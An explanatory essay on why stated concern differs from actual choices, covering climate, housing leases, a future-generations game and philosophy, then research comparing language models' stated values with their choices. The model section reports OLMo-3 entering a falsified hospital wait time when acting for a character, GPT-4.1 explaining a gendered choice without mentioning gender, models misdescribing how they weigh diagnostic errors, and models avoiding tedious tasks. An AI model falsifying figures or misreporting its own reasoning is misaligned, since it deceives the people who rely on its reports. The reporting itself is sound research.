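The exercises slightly changed what people professed. Making climate change seem closer in space and time raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for policy the most, by 2.6%. Frightening or upsetting information raised sharing by 12.1%. None of the 11 exercises increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

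The letter bears most directly on stated and revealed scope. In this experiment, spending a few minutes putting their concern for a future person into words increased people's support for policies that would help that person, but did not lead them to do more tedious work for the climate.

The decrease may have little to do with concern. The exercises took time, so participants in those groups may have been more tired or more eager to finish by the time they saw the numbers. Tree planting is also a poor measure of everything a person might do about the climate. Someone can sincerely support a carbon tax and still find marking numbers a strange way to plant trees.

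In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), Zaval, Markowitz and Weber asked some of their American participants to write about how they wanted future generations to remember them. All participants could then donate part of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity. Those who had written about their legacy gave more than the others and reported stronger environmental beliefs and intentions.

That experiment had only a few hundred participants, so the much larger study deserves more weight on whether such exercises generally work. But the two studies also used different tasks. The pleasant thought of being remembered well is a near-term proxy, and the experiment did not include a donation with no distant effect. Donors may therefore have given the extra money for the sake of their self-image, to help people in the future, or both.

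### Explanations for the gap

Like Colin at the public meeting, people may exaggerate their concern to make a good impression. Murphy and colleagues found some support for this. For the same stated amount, real payments were about 42% lower in studies that gathered participants in a classroom, laboratory or church hall than in studies that reached them individually. But most of the group studies also used students, so the researchers could not separate the two effects.

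Psychologists have tested the idea more directly with questionnaires that measure how far people describe themselves in flattering terms. Vesely and Klöckner (2020), in *Social Desirability in Environmental Psychology Research*, combined such studies and found only weak links between people's scores and the environmental attitudes and behaviour they reported. This finding gives little reason to think that most professed concern is insincere, although the method relies on differences between people and would miss an exaggeration that everyone shares.

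Another explanation is that one person's act makes almost no difference. Withdrawing an allowance removes at most one tonne in a world that emits tens of billions a year. In the American experiment, telling people the true share of their fellow citizens who try to fight global warming raised donations. This may be because people hold back when they think they are acting alone, or because they want to do what others do. But many people give even when their gift has no effect, as Crumpler and Grossman's students did. The smallness of the effect can therefore reduce payments, but it can't fully explain who pays.

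Habit and convenience account for some very large differences in what people buy. *Domestic Uptake of Green Energy Promoted by Opt-Out Tariffs* (Ebeling and Lotz, 2015) describes an experiment with about 42,000 households on a German electricity supplier's website. Some customers had to tick a box to get electricity from renewable sources, which cost slightly more. For others, the box was already ticked. Among customers who took out a contract, 7% of the first group ticked the box, and 69% of the second group left it ticked. Customers were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups were equally concerned about the climate on average.

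An observer who saw only the first group would conclude that almost nobody's choices took the climate into account, and one who saw only the second would conclude that most people's did. The responses to the box don't justify either conclusion. To measure *s*(*d*), a researcher would have to keep the box the same and vary the electricity's effect on the climate.

In *Green and Greenback* (2003), Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer found that environmental concern predicts behavior mainly when acting on it requires little sacrifice. For example, it correlates more strongly with recycling than with giving up a car. Real but moderate concern would produce this pattern, since it would be enough to motivate small sacrifices but not large ones. The evidence on hypothetical bias fits this explanation, because people seem to overstate what they would pay by more when the sum is larger.

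### Near and far in the mind

According to construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, the gap arises because people think about distant events abstractly, focusing on why they would do something, and about near events concretely, focusing on how. For example, someone moving house next year thinks of the move as a new beginning, but the night before it she thinks about packing boxes. Distance here includes time, space, social distance, and how unlikely an event is.

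The theory predicts that a question about the year 3000 brings Ruth's general values to mind, so she says that future people matter, while a payment due today makes her think about the price and the form to fill in. Her statement and her choice would then both be sincere, and they would differ because she was thinking more abstractly when she made the statement. An imagined payment is also more psychologically distant than a real one, which could explain hypothetical bias too.

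The theory also suggests that people would act more if the distant outcome felt near. Vlasceanu and colleagues included an exercise to make it feel near, which raised belief but not tree planting. That counts against the simple version of the theory, in which distance alone keeps people from acting. A defender could reply that nearness makes people think about the burdens of acting as well as the harm, so the theory doesn't firmly predict that they will do more work.

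That flexibility is a weakness, and the evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. An influential 2015 meta-analysis reported a medium-sized effect of distance on abstract thinking. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the literature with methods that correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals That Evidence for and Size of Construal Level Theory Effects Is Substantially Overestimated*. There is stronger evidence that people pay less than their words suggest because of ordinary costs and convenience.

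### How well intentions predict behaviour

Stated intentions help predict behavior, despite the many examples of people failing to act on them. In *Intention-Behavior Relations* (2002), the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies, many of them about health, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they did. If half of a group intends to do something and half of the group does it, a correlation of 0.53 means that about 77% of those who intended to act did so, compared with 23% of the others.

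Correlations may exaggerate the influence of intentions on behaviour, because someone who has cycled to work for years will both intend to cycle tomorrow and do it. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore reviews 47 experiments that successfully changed people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so changing intentions does change behaviour, but by about half as much. The exercises in the 63-country study changed beliefs and support very little, which makes the lack of extra tree planting less surprising.

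Much of this research also relies on people's own reports of their behaviour. Kormos and Gifford (2014), in *The Validity of Self-Report Measures of Proenvironmental Behavior*, compared such reports with direct measurements, such as meter readings, and found a correlation of about 0.46. People who report saving more energy do tend to save more, but their reports are only a rough guide to what they do. A study that compares stated concern with reported recycling therefore only partly tests whether concerned people recycle more.

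Surveys are better at ranking goods than at predicting what individuals will do. Carson describes an analysis of 616 comparisons between survey estimates of a good's value and estimates for about the same good based on people's behaviour, such as what visitors spent on travelling to a park. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98. In Murphy and colleagues' data, stated amounts alone account for 83% of the variation in real payments, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, since almost any method would find that people value a national park more than a carton of strawberries. But it means that a survey can be wrong about amounts by a factor of two and still rank most goods correctly.

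Nearly all of these tests concern goods that researchers could deliver within months, such as hunting permits or the withdrawal of allowances, because the real payment had to buy something. Researchers can't deliver a benefit in the year 3000 in the same way, so nobody knows whether the ratio of stated to actual payments is similar for benefits that distant. An American government panel once suggested halving the sums that people state in surveys, but even a known ratio would be of little use with Ruth, because she says only that she cares and doesn't state a sum.

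## Choices that reach further than words

People who answer surveys about birds or the climate usually promise more than they pay. But people's choices can also depend on outcomes more distant than any they mention. Housing is a well-measured example, because in some countries people can buy a home either permanently or for a fixed number of years.

### The far end of a lease

In England, Wales and Singapore, the buyer of a freehold owns the home permanently. A leasehold lasts for a set term, often 99 or 999 years, after which the home returns to the freeholder. The leaseholder pays almost the whole cost at the start and can later sell the remaining years. If a freehold flat costs more than an identical flat with 100 years left on its lease, the difference is what buyers will pay now for the use of the flat after those 100 years.

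In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014) measured this difference using almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales and about 380,000 private home sales in Singapore. They compared homes in the same area that sold at about the same time, and adjusted for features such as size and age.

| Years left on the lease | Price compared with a freehold |
|---|---|
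| England and Wales, 80–99 | 16% lower |
| England and Wales, 100–124 | 10% lower |
| England and Wales, 125–149 | 8% lower |
| England and Wales, 150–300 | 3% lower |
| England and Wales, 700 or more | about the same |
| Singapore, 71–85 | 24% lower |
| Singapore, 96–100 | 12% lower |
| Singapore, 800 or more | about the same |

In a sample of 29,000 London flats, landlords asked for roughly the same rent whatever the length of the lease, which suggests that flats with shorter leases aren't worse flats. Buyers also don't seem to dislike leases as such, since they paid as much for the longest ones as for freeholds.

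If buyers discount future rents at a constant rate *r*, and rents grow at a rate *g*, a lease with *T* years left should cost less than a freehold by the fraction

*e*<sup>−(*r* − *g*)*T*</sup>

Giglio and colleagues put the average return on housing at 6.5% a year, which they consider a cautious figure, and the growth of rents at 0.7%. At those rates, a 100-year lease would cost only 0.3% less than a freehold. The actual difference is 10 to 15%, which implies a much lower discount rate for distant rents. They put that rate below 2.6%, which fits a difference of 15%, but the same calculation gives about 3% for a difference of 10%, still less than half the average return. To match both the return and the lease prices, they use a discount rate that falls from about 13% for the near future towards 1.4% for the very distant future.

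With *r* − *g* at 1.9%, the years after a 700-year lease ends would add only about 50 pence to the price of a £300,000 freehold, far too little for any study of house prices to detect. The equal prices of 700-year leases and freeholds therefore don't show that buyers ignore those years.

### Buyers who plan to sell

These prices depend on what happens more than a century from now, but they don't show that any buyer thinks that far ahead. Suppose Priya buys a flat with 105 years left on the lease for £270,000, which is 10% less than the £300,000 price of a comparable freehold. She plans to sell in ten years, when 95 years will be left. If freehold prices stay the same and buyers still treat leases as they do now, she will get £252,000, or 16% less than the freehold price. That £18,000 loss within ten years is reason enough for her to pay attention to the lease's length.

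Her buyer can reason in the same way, and so can the next. A chain of about ten owners, each looking no more than ten years ahead, could connect today's price to the year the lease ends. The chain may be shorter in practice, because most British leaseholders can buy a 90-year extension. Of the extensions that Giglio and colleagues could identify, 84% were for leases with less than 80 years left. One of Priya's successors will probably face a bill for an extension in the middle of this century, long before anyone could lose the flat.

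The test for revealed scope requires everything nearer than the distant effect to stay the same, including the resale price, which is Priya's near-term proxy. Suppose the government promised to buy back any flat after ten years at the price of a comparable freehold. Priya would then pay as much for the lease as for the freehold, so her *s*(*d*) at 105 years is zero. A buyer who wanted her great-grandchildren to live in the flat would still pay extra for the freehold.

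Nobody has run this experiment, so the number of buyers of each kind is unknown. Giglio and colleagues compared freeholders with leaseholders in a large housing survey and found them very similar in income and other characteristics, so they think it unlikely that a stronger wish among freeholders to leave something to heirs explains the prices. But the similarity doesn't show how many people in either group have such a wish.

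The low discount rate is also a limited measure of concern for future people. Giglio and colleagues apply it to climate policy, where economists have argued for decades about how much weight to give distant harms. Priya can sell the distant years of her flat, but someone who pays to prevent a flood in 2131 usually has nothing to sell in 2036, so no buyers will pay her for the benefits that come after that.

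### A pool that passes from group to group

In the housing market, a distant date affects the price even if no buyer cares about it. A group can also act as if its members don't care about people who come later, even when most of them do. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment, the Intergenerational Goods Game, that produced this result.

Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills to 100 for another five players, the next "generation". If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow. The researchers recruited Americans online and paid them 50 cents, plus a bonus of up to a dollar that depended on the game.

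A player who takes 10 units, her fair share, gives up half of what she could have had, and later players can't repay her. If every generation shows the same restraint, the expected total across generations is 50/(1 − 0.8) = 250 units, compared with 100 if the first generation takes everything.

The researchers started 20 pools in which each player decided alone how much to take. Although 68% of players took 10 units or fewer, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full. Two were full for the third generation and none for the fourth. In 20 other pools, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 stayed full until the game ended.

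Hauser and colleagues randomly assigned players to decide alone or by vote, so the two groups were similar on average. Suppose three players want to take 10 units each and two want to take 20. If they decide alone, they take 70 in total and empty the pool. Under the voting rule, each player takes the median vote of 10, so the total is 50 and the pool refills.

A post about the study on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics raises the question of whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or gave those who already did the confidence to act. A rough calculation suggests that much of the improvement required no change in the players. If each player independently takes 10 units with probability 0.68 and otherwise takes 20, all five must take 10 for the pool to survive, which happens 0.68<sup>5</sup> ≈ 15% of the time. Three are enough under the voting rule, so the same players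 save the pool about 81% of the time.

The players also behaved differently. Under the voting rule, 88% proposed 10 units or fewer, which raises the figure in this calculation to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues attribute the change to conditional cooperation, meaning that some people will make a sacrifice for later players only if they expect it to work. A player who decides alone needs all four others to hold back, but a voter needs only two, and the vote ensures that nobody in her group takes more than she does.

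Voting would not have helped if everyone had been selfish, because the most profitable vote is for 20 units. It also failed in a version where three players were bound by a vote among themselves while the other two chose for themselves how much to take. In simulations of 15 generations based on the players' actual decisions, 1.5% of pools survived under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full vote.

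The "future" in this game is a group of strangers who play soon afterwards, so it shows little about concern for the next century. The game also has no version in which players know that nobody will follow them. Two voting conditions came closest, lowering the chance of another generation to 70% and 60%. The share of pools that survived fell by only about 5 percentage points with each step. Some players may therefore have held back out of fairness or habit, and might have done so even if they had known they were the last generation.

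### A group's scope and its members'

Revealed scope depends on how much people must give up to act and on the size of the distant effect. In the game, it also depends on the rules for choosing. A player who takes 20 units when she decides alone may vote for 10, and neither choice is her "real" scope. A description of her scope has to include the condition that she will give something up for later players if others must do so too.

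To predict what a group will do, one has to know both its members' scopes and how its rules combine their choices, for example by adding them up, taking the median or passing them along a chain of sales. Averaging the members' scopes doesn't give the group's scope. If researchers had asked the players who decided alone whether they cared about the next generation, most would probably have said yes, and most of their choices would have matched that answer, but the group still emptied the pool. A survey of flat buyers might find hardly any who care about 2131, yet flats whose leases end around then sell for less.

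Inferring a member's scope from the group's is equally unsafe. A player who votes for 20 units, and so against providing for the next generation, may still belong to a group that leaves half the pool for its successors.

### If nobody came after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that even one person's choices can depend on future people more than she realises. In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks what we would do if we knew we would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He thinks many of our projects would seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher, for instance, may be working towards a cure that is decades away, and even an immediate cure would help people only briefly.

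Part of our dismay would be for friends and relatives who would die early. To exclude this, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still live a full life, but nobody will come after them. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He expects some things to keep their importance, such as relief from severe pain and, probably, friendship.

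Everyone alive today will die in the not too distant future, and no government treats this as a crisis. The infertile world Scheffler imagines has no extra deaths, only an absence of future people whom nobody alive has met. He concludes that in one respect the existence of these future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He thinks we rarely say so because we take it for granted that humanity will continue.

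The conjecture is in effect a prediction about *s*(*d*), that people would choose differently if there were no later generations, even if present lives stayed the same. It is not a claim that people work harder for future generations than for themselves. Scheffler distinguishes being motivated to help future generations from depending on them for confidence in what one does. Ruth could depend on them even if she had never given a euro to help them. If she learned that her present pupils were the last people who would ever live, she might find it hard to go on teaching as before.

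That is compatible with Ruth's indifference to humanity ending in 2900. Scheffler discusses a scene in *Annie Hall* where nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the breakup is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to survive for a long and indefinite period after their deaths, but not forever. His conjecture may extend Ruth's revealed scope by some generations, but not close to the year 3000.

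### Objections to the conjecture

The infertile world also changes the near future, since the last generation would have nobody to look after it in old age. People might despair for that reason alone. Scheffler replies that they would still see the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if robots could guarantee their comfort. Removing the worry about old age is the right kind of control, but he only imagines how people would respond.

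Reviewing Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*, the philosopher Mark Johnston also objects that something can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more than the things we value. Otherwise, the Big Bang would matter more to us than our families. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection that used oxygen as the example. He answered that future people, unlike oxygen, also matter to us in their own right, and that we would see their absence as a reason to give up our projects. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't establish that strangers matter more than the people we love.

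Johnston also doubts the comparison between the two reactions. We have always known that our friends are mortal, and we already take this into account in caring for them, whereas we don't think of humanity as having a normal lifespan. A fairer test would make people choose. In one of his examples, everyone you care about will die in an hour unless you save them, but if you do, humanity will end after they have lived out their lives. Even this test is unfair, he adds, because the future people greatly outnumber your friends, so a little general benevolence could decide the choice.

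Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt argue in their commentaries for the book that the conjecture gives us selfish reasons to want humanity to continue, since our own lives would lose much of their value if it ended. Scheffler thinks it matters little whether we call this egoism. But the motive does affect how far into the future the concern extends. Johnston points out that a few more generations might be enough to keep up our spirits, and then self-interest would give us no reason to prevent disasters after that. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, rejects more of the argument and holds that value and meaning might survive in both of Scheffler's scenarios.

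All of these claims rest on imagined reactions, which are stated responses. Scheffler admits that such conjectures are "of questionable reliability" and impossible to verify. Johnston suspects that he would react differently from how he imagines, partly because he would like to think well of himself. Saying that you would give up your research if humanity were ending is much like saying that you would pay for the nets over the oil ponds. The conjecture may be true, but so far the only evidence that people's choices reach further than their words is what people say they would do.

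Smaller endings could provide evidence from actual choices. Suppose a parish learns that its church will close in thirty years, when the last of its present members will be very old. Its members would have an ordinary reason to stop saving for a new organ that would outlast them. If the choir also stopped learning new music that it could perform for decades, that would support Scheffler's conjecture, unless the choir had stopped because it was too small to sing.

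## Language models: the values they state and the options they choose

A language model can express a preference in three ways. It can state a value, for instance that honesty matters more than kindness. It can pick an option in an imagined case, such as one where a nurse must decide whether to tell a patient the truth. Or it can pick between tasks, such as sorting a list of forty words or a list of eighty, and then have to do the one it picked.

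Researchers have used the term "revealed preference" for both kinds of choice. But an answer about the nurse is a stated preference in the economists' sense, because no patient hears the truth or a lie as a result. Most experiments on models compare general statements with answers about imagined cases, so they test whether the model's statements are consistent. An inconsistency means that at least one is a poor guide to what the model would do, but both could be wrong about that even when they are consistent.

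### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They put each question to the models in ten wordings to find out which principle a model favoured and how often. They then gave it several concrete cases for each question and calculated

*D* = |P(principle | case) − P(principle)|

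where P(principle) is the share of general answers that follow the favoured principle, and P(principle | case) is the share of choices in the cases that follow it. On average, *D* was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a shift of that size, a model that endorsed a principle in 90% of its general answers might follow it in only about 53% of the cases.

Some of these shifts are not contradictions. When asked a general question, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and when it controlled an imaginary car, it swerved to hit one person and spare five. It did not swerve when that would have killed two people to spare five. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from the stated principle, but the general question was only about sacrificing one life.

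In two cases about dating, GPT-4.1 picked the more attractive of two partners for Peter and the better-paid one for Kate, although Peter and Kate had the same looks and income and their possible partners differed in the same ways. When the researchers asked about Kate, the model explained its choice in terms of compatibility and did not mention that she was a woman, the only relevant difference between the cases.

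Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had to exclude it from the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though it was told to pick one of two answers. It did pick an option in the concrete cases, so a model can state hardly any preferences in general terms and still choose between specific options.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared the ranking of values that models state with the ranking their choices reveal. They took 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. To find the stated ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which value mattered more in every possible pair. To find the revealed ranking, they used the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers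 that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping dying patients. A language model had labelled the values behind each action, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. Chiu and colleagues then ranked the values by converting these wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is the number of values, then

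*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> / [*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1)]

The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their stated values and 1st in their choices, which by itself lowers each correlation by about 0.25.

The safer conclusion from these negative correlations is that the models' stated rankings were of no use for predicting their choices, not that the models choose the opposite of what they profess. With only 16 values, chance could plausibly explain any correlation between about -0.5 and 0.5. The conclusion also rests on just two models, and newer models have since replaced both.

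Chiu and colleagues found that the models' choices were more consistent than their statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude scored 0.76 for choices and 0.55 for statements, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.63. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they measured the consistency of choices across settings such as healthcare and education, but that of statements across five wordings of the question. One wording asked which value the model acts on "in practice", which calls for a prediction, and another asked which value is more important, so a consistent person could answer the two differently.

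### The same test for people

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 55 people a similar test, based on ten basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, achievement and benevolence. To report their values, models and people answered a standard questionnaire about how much they resembled 40 short portraits. They also chose among four possible actions, each expressing a different value, in cases drawn from 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about jobs, money, studies, relationships and everyday ethics. The people spent about two hours on the questionnaire and some 120 cases, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 47 who passed the attention checks.

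The correlation between reported values and chosen actions was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Reported values therefore account for about 10% of the variation in chosen actions for the models and about 17% for the people. Because each profile consists of only ten values, this is weak evidence of a real difference between the models and the people.

The human participants' answers matched their questionnaires poorly, which helps to interpret the figure for models. The gap between imagined and real payments arises when money changes hands, but nobody in this study paid or did anything. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from comparing two very different kinds of question, such as how much one resembles a portrait of an ambitious person and whether a stranger should leave graduate school.

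The models identified the action a value recommends far more reliably than their own reported values predicted their choices, so the mismatch did not come from misunderstanding the values. When Huang and colleagues told four of the models which value to look for, the models found the matching action 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds that value, with the largest drop, 6.6 percentage points, in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on achievement.

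The ten models also chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between any two of them, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 between individual people. Rewording the prompts changed the models' questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average but their choices by only 2.5%. This fits Chiu and colleagues' finding that choices are the steadier measure, although a model may answer an imagined case consistently and still act differently in a real one.

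### When a model may decline to choose

All of these experiments required the models to choose, so a model with no preference between privacy and justice would still be recorded as having one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated Chiu and colleagues' comparison using 24 models and varied whether a model could also answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on the circumstances.

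| When stating values | When choosing in the dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| May decline | Must choose | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

The stated correlation rose because Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before they ranked the values. Suppose a model has a firm preference for truthfulness over creativity but no preference between privacy and justice. If it has to choose, its nearly random answer about privacy and justice affects the ranking as much as its firm answer about truthfulness and creativity, but if it may decline, only the firm answer counts.

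The same step explains the collapse in the last row. Many models also declined to choose in most of the dilemmas, and some versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model declined in nearly all of them. This left too few choices to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero in this condition therefore shows that the models rarely chose an option, and is little evidence of whether their words and choices conflict.

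The 0.7 for Llama covers only comparisons in which the model took a side, so it shouldn't be taken as the model's true figure. Models declined to take a side in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Surveys of people have a similar remedy, since asking respondents how certain they are reduces hypothetical bias. With both methods, researchers learn more about firm preferences but nothing about the rest.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. A few small models then chose somewhat more in line with their ranking, but many chose less in line with it, including all the Claude models in the study. The absence of the ranking from the prompt therefore doesn't explain why their choices differed from what they had stated.

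The values a model expresses also depend on the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five small open models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking your food. The models either just named an action or wrote five, ten or twenty arguments, starting with the most important. The values behind the short answers correlated only weakly with the order of the arguments. Asking for five arguments also produced a rather different ranking from asking for ten or twenty.

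A correlation between what a model says and what it chooses therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. Anyone who reports one should also report whether the model could decline to answer, how long its answers were, and how many wordings the researchers tried.

### Thinking before answering

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tests whether a model follows its stated values more closely when it reasons first, as one might expect given that people often act against their values in haste. Its method, VALDI, has the model state its values for each case separately, so the model doesn't have to work out how general principles apply to particular cases. Given someone's dilemma, the model marks each of Schwartz's ten values as one that the advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. In separate runs, it writes the advice either at once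 or after four steps of reasoning. Another language model then judges which values the advice supports.

The researchers scored the match from 0 to 1, giving rare marks as much influence as common ones. Random marks would score about 0.3.

| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |

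Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often brought up achievement, power or stimulation while reasoning but left them out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", the appearance of principled reasoning without the matching behaviour. Having a second system check and rewrite the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did.

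The name may be too harsh for some of these cases. The scoring treats a value the advice omits as one it is neutral about. A model loses points if it marks achievement as worth encouraging, considers it, and decides that a grieving student needs to hear about something else, though a good adviser might do the same. The scores show that reasoning did not reliably bring the advice closer to the stated values, but a lower score does not always mean worse advice.

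*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a narrower test and found a more favourable result for reasoning. Each scenario has a fixed menu of options and comes in two versions. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and must enter the average emergency room wait, which was thirty-eight minutes. The hospital will get a bonus, which pays for three jobs including Dana's, only if the figure is below thirty. The model says which option Dana should choose in one version and acts as Dana in the other. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter thirty-eight minutes, but as Dana it entered twenty-nine in 20 of 32 attempts.

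Reblitz-Richardson also wrote a twin of each scenario without the temptation, for example with no bonus and no threatened jobs. This allows a subtraction like the one that defines *s*(*d*):

*E* = (*p*<sub>acting</sub> − *p*<sub>judging</sub>) − (*p*<sub>acting, twin</sub> − *p*<sub>judging, twin</sub>)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the forbidden option. In scenarios where OLMo-3 had taken that option at least some of the time, the four averages were 0.44, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.16. The gap between acting and judging was therefore 0.18 with the temptation and 0.12 without it, and *E* was 0.054 before rounding. About two thirds of the apparent gap had nothing to do with temptation. Some of it probably arose because the model reasoned before judging but had to act at once.

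When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B reasoned about the stakes before acting, they chose the forbidden option less often. This doesn't directly contradict the findings of Rakshit and colleagues, who scored free-form advice against ten values, whereas here the model only had to repeat one option from a list. But reasoning moved the models towards whatever rule the scenario stated. In a further set of cases, it moved OLMo-3 towards a written rule even when following the rule would harm someone who was not present, though the effect was much weaker in Llama. A model can therefore act more in line with a professed rule without giving more weight to the people the rule affects.

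### Two recipes on one network

The same study offers the clearest evidence on where such gaps come from. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each post-trained the same pre-trained network, Llama-3.1-8B. Across 586 scenarios, temptation widened the gap between judging and acting by 0.028 in Meta's version and by 0.001 in Ai2's version, Tulu 3, a difference of 0.027 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.037).

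To check that the test could have detected a gap in Tulu 3, Reblitz-Richardson used instructions that ordered the forbidden action, and both versions moved towards it by about 0.6. Tulu 3 already showed no gap after the first stage of its post-training, so whatever causes the two recipes to produce different results takes effect early. The recipes differ in too many ways to identify that cause.

The effects and the models are small, and the scenario about Dana's hospital was hypothetical. Even so, the comparison shows that pre-training alone doesn't determine whether a model's choices match its judgments. Developers can train two assistants from the same network and find that only one of them chooses tempting options that it has judged wrong.

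### The costs implied by a diagnosis

Another way to compare words with choices is to work out what a model must care about for its decisions to make sense. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with medical diagnoses. A model read a patient's details and estimated the probability *p* of a disease. In a separate prompt, it declared the patient ill, declared the patient healthy, or deferred the decision. If a false alarm costs *c*<sub>FP</sub> and a missed disease costs *c*<sub>FN</sub>, the expected cost of each diagnosis is

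ill: (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>FP</sub>

healthy: *p* × *c*<sub>FN</sub>

Suppose the model puts the probability of disease at 20% and declares the patient healthy. It is then acting as though 0.2 × *c*<sub>FN</sub> is less than 0.8 × *c*<sub>FP</sub>, which means that a missed disease is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it has stated that a miss is ten times as bad, its decision contradicts that statement.

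A single decision only puts a limit on how a model weighs the errors, so Yamin and colleagues estimated the penalties for errors and for deferring that best explained many decisions together. They also asked the models how they weighed the errors, then counted how many decisions the estimated and stated penalties would each have predicted.

| Model | Predicted by the costs it reported | Predicted by the costs inferred from its decisions |
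|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

The inferred costs have an advantage over the reported ones because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were used to predict. Some models also deferred almost every time for certain diseases, a pattern that is easy to predict once it has been observed. But if those models had described themselves accurately, they would have reported a near-zero cost for deferring, and their reports would have predicted the pattern too. The difference is small for Llama, so the evidence that models describe themselves poorly comes mainly from the other three.

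The models also did not reliably adopt costs that the researchers specified. Their decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 shifted the wrong way in 12.5% of the settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Adding a probability to the prompt made the models more willing to commit to a diagnosis, so the costs inferred from their choices, like the values they state, depend on how researchers ask the question.

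### Choosing a task and then doing it

None of the choices described so far had real consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Gu and colleagues in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Gu and colleagues' "revealed" condition told a model that it was steering a vehicle towards five people. The model had no reason to believe this, so Wang and colleagues regard its response as another answer to a hypothetical question. They describe Yamin and colleagues' work as a direct test of revealed preferences, but the same objection seems to apply, since no patient received the diagnosis.

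In their own experiments, the researchers had 20 models from ten companies name one of two tasks on the first line of an answer and then carry it out. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 40 or 80 items. Three kinds of task were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically, and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were inventing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke meanings for acronyms. Each model made 900 such choices.

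Wang and colleagues tested whether models avoid tedious work or just long answers by comparing tedious and creative tasks that needed about the same number of output tokens. Most models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 among the nine that do not reason, which could be chance. The reasoning models also tended to choose the longer version of creative tasks, so they were not just saving tokens.

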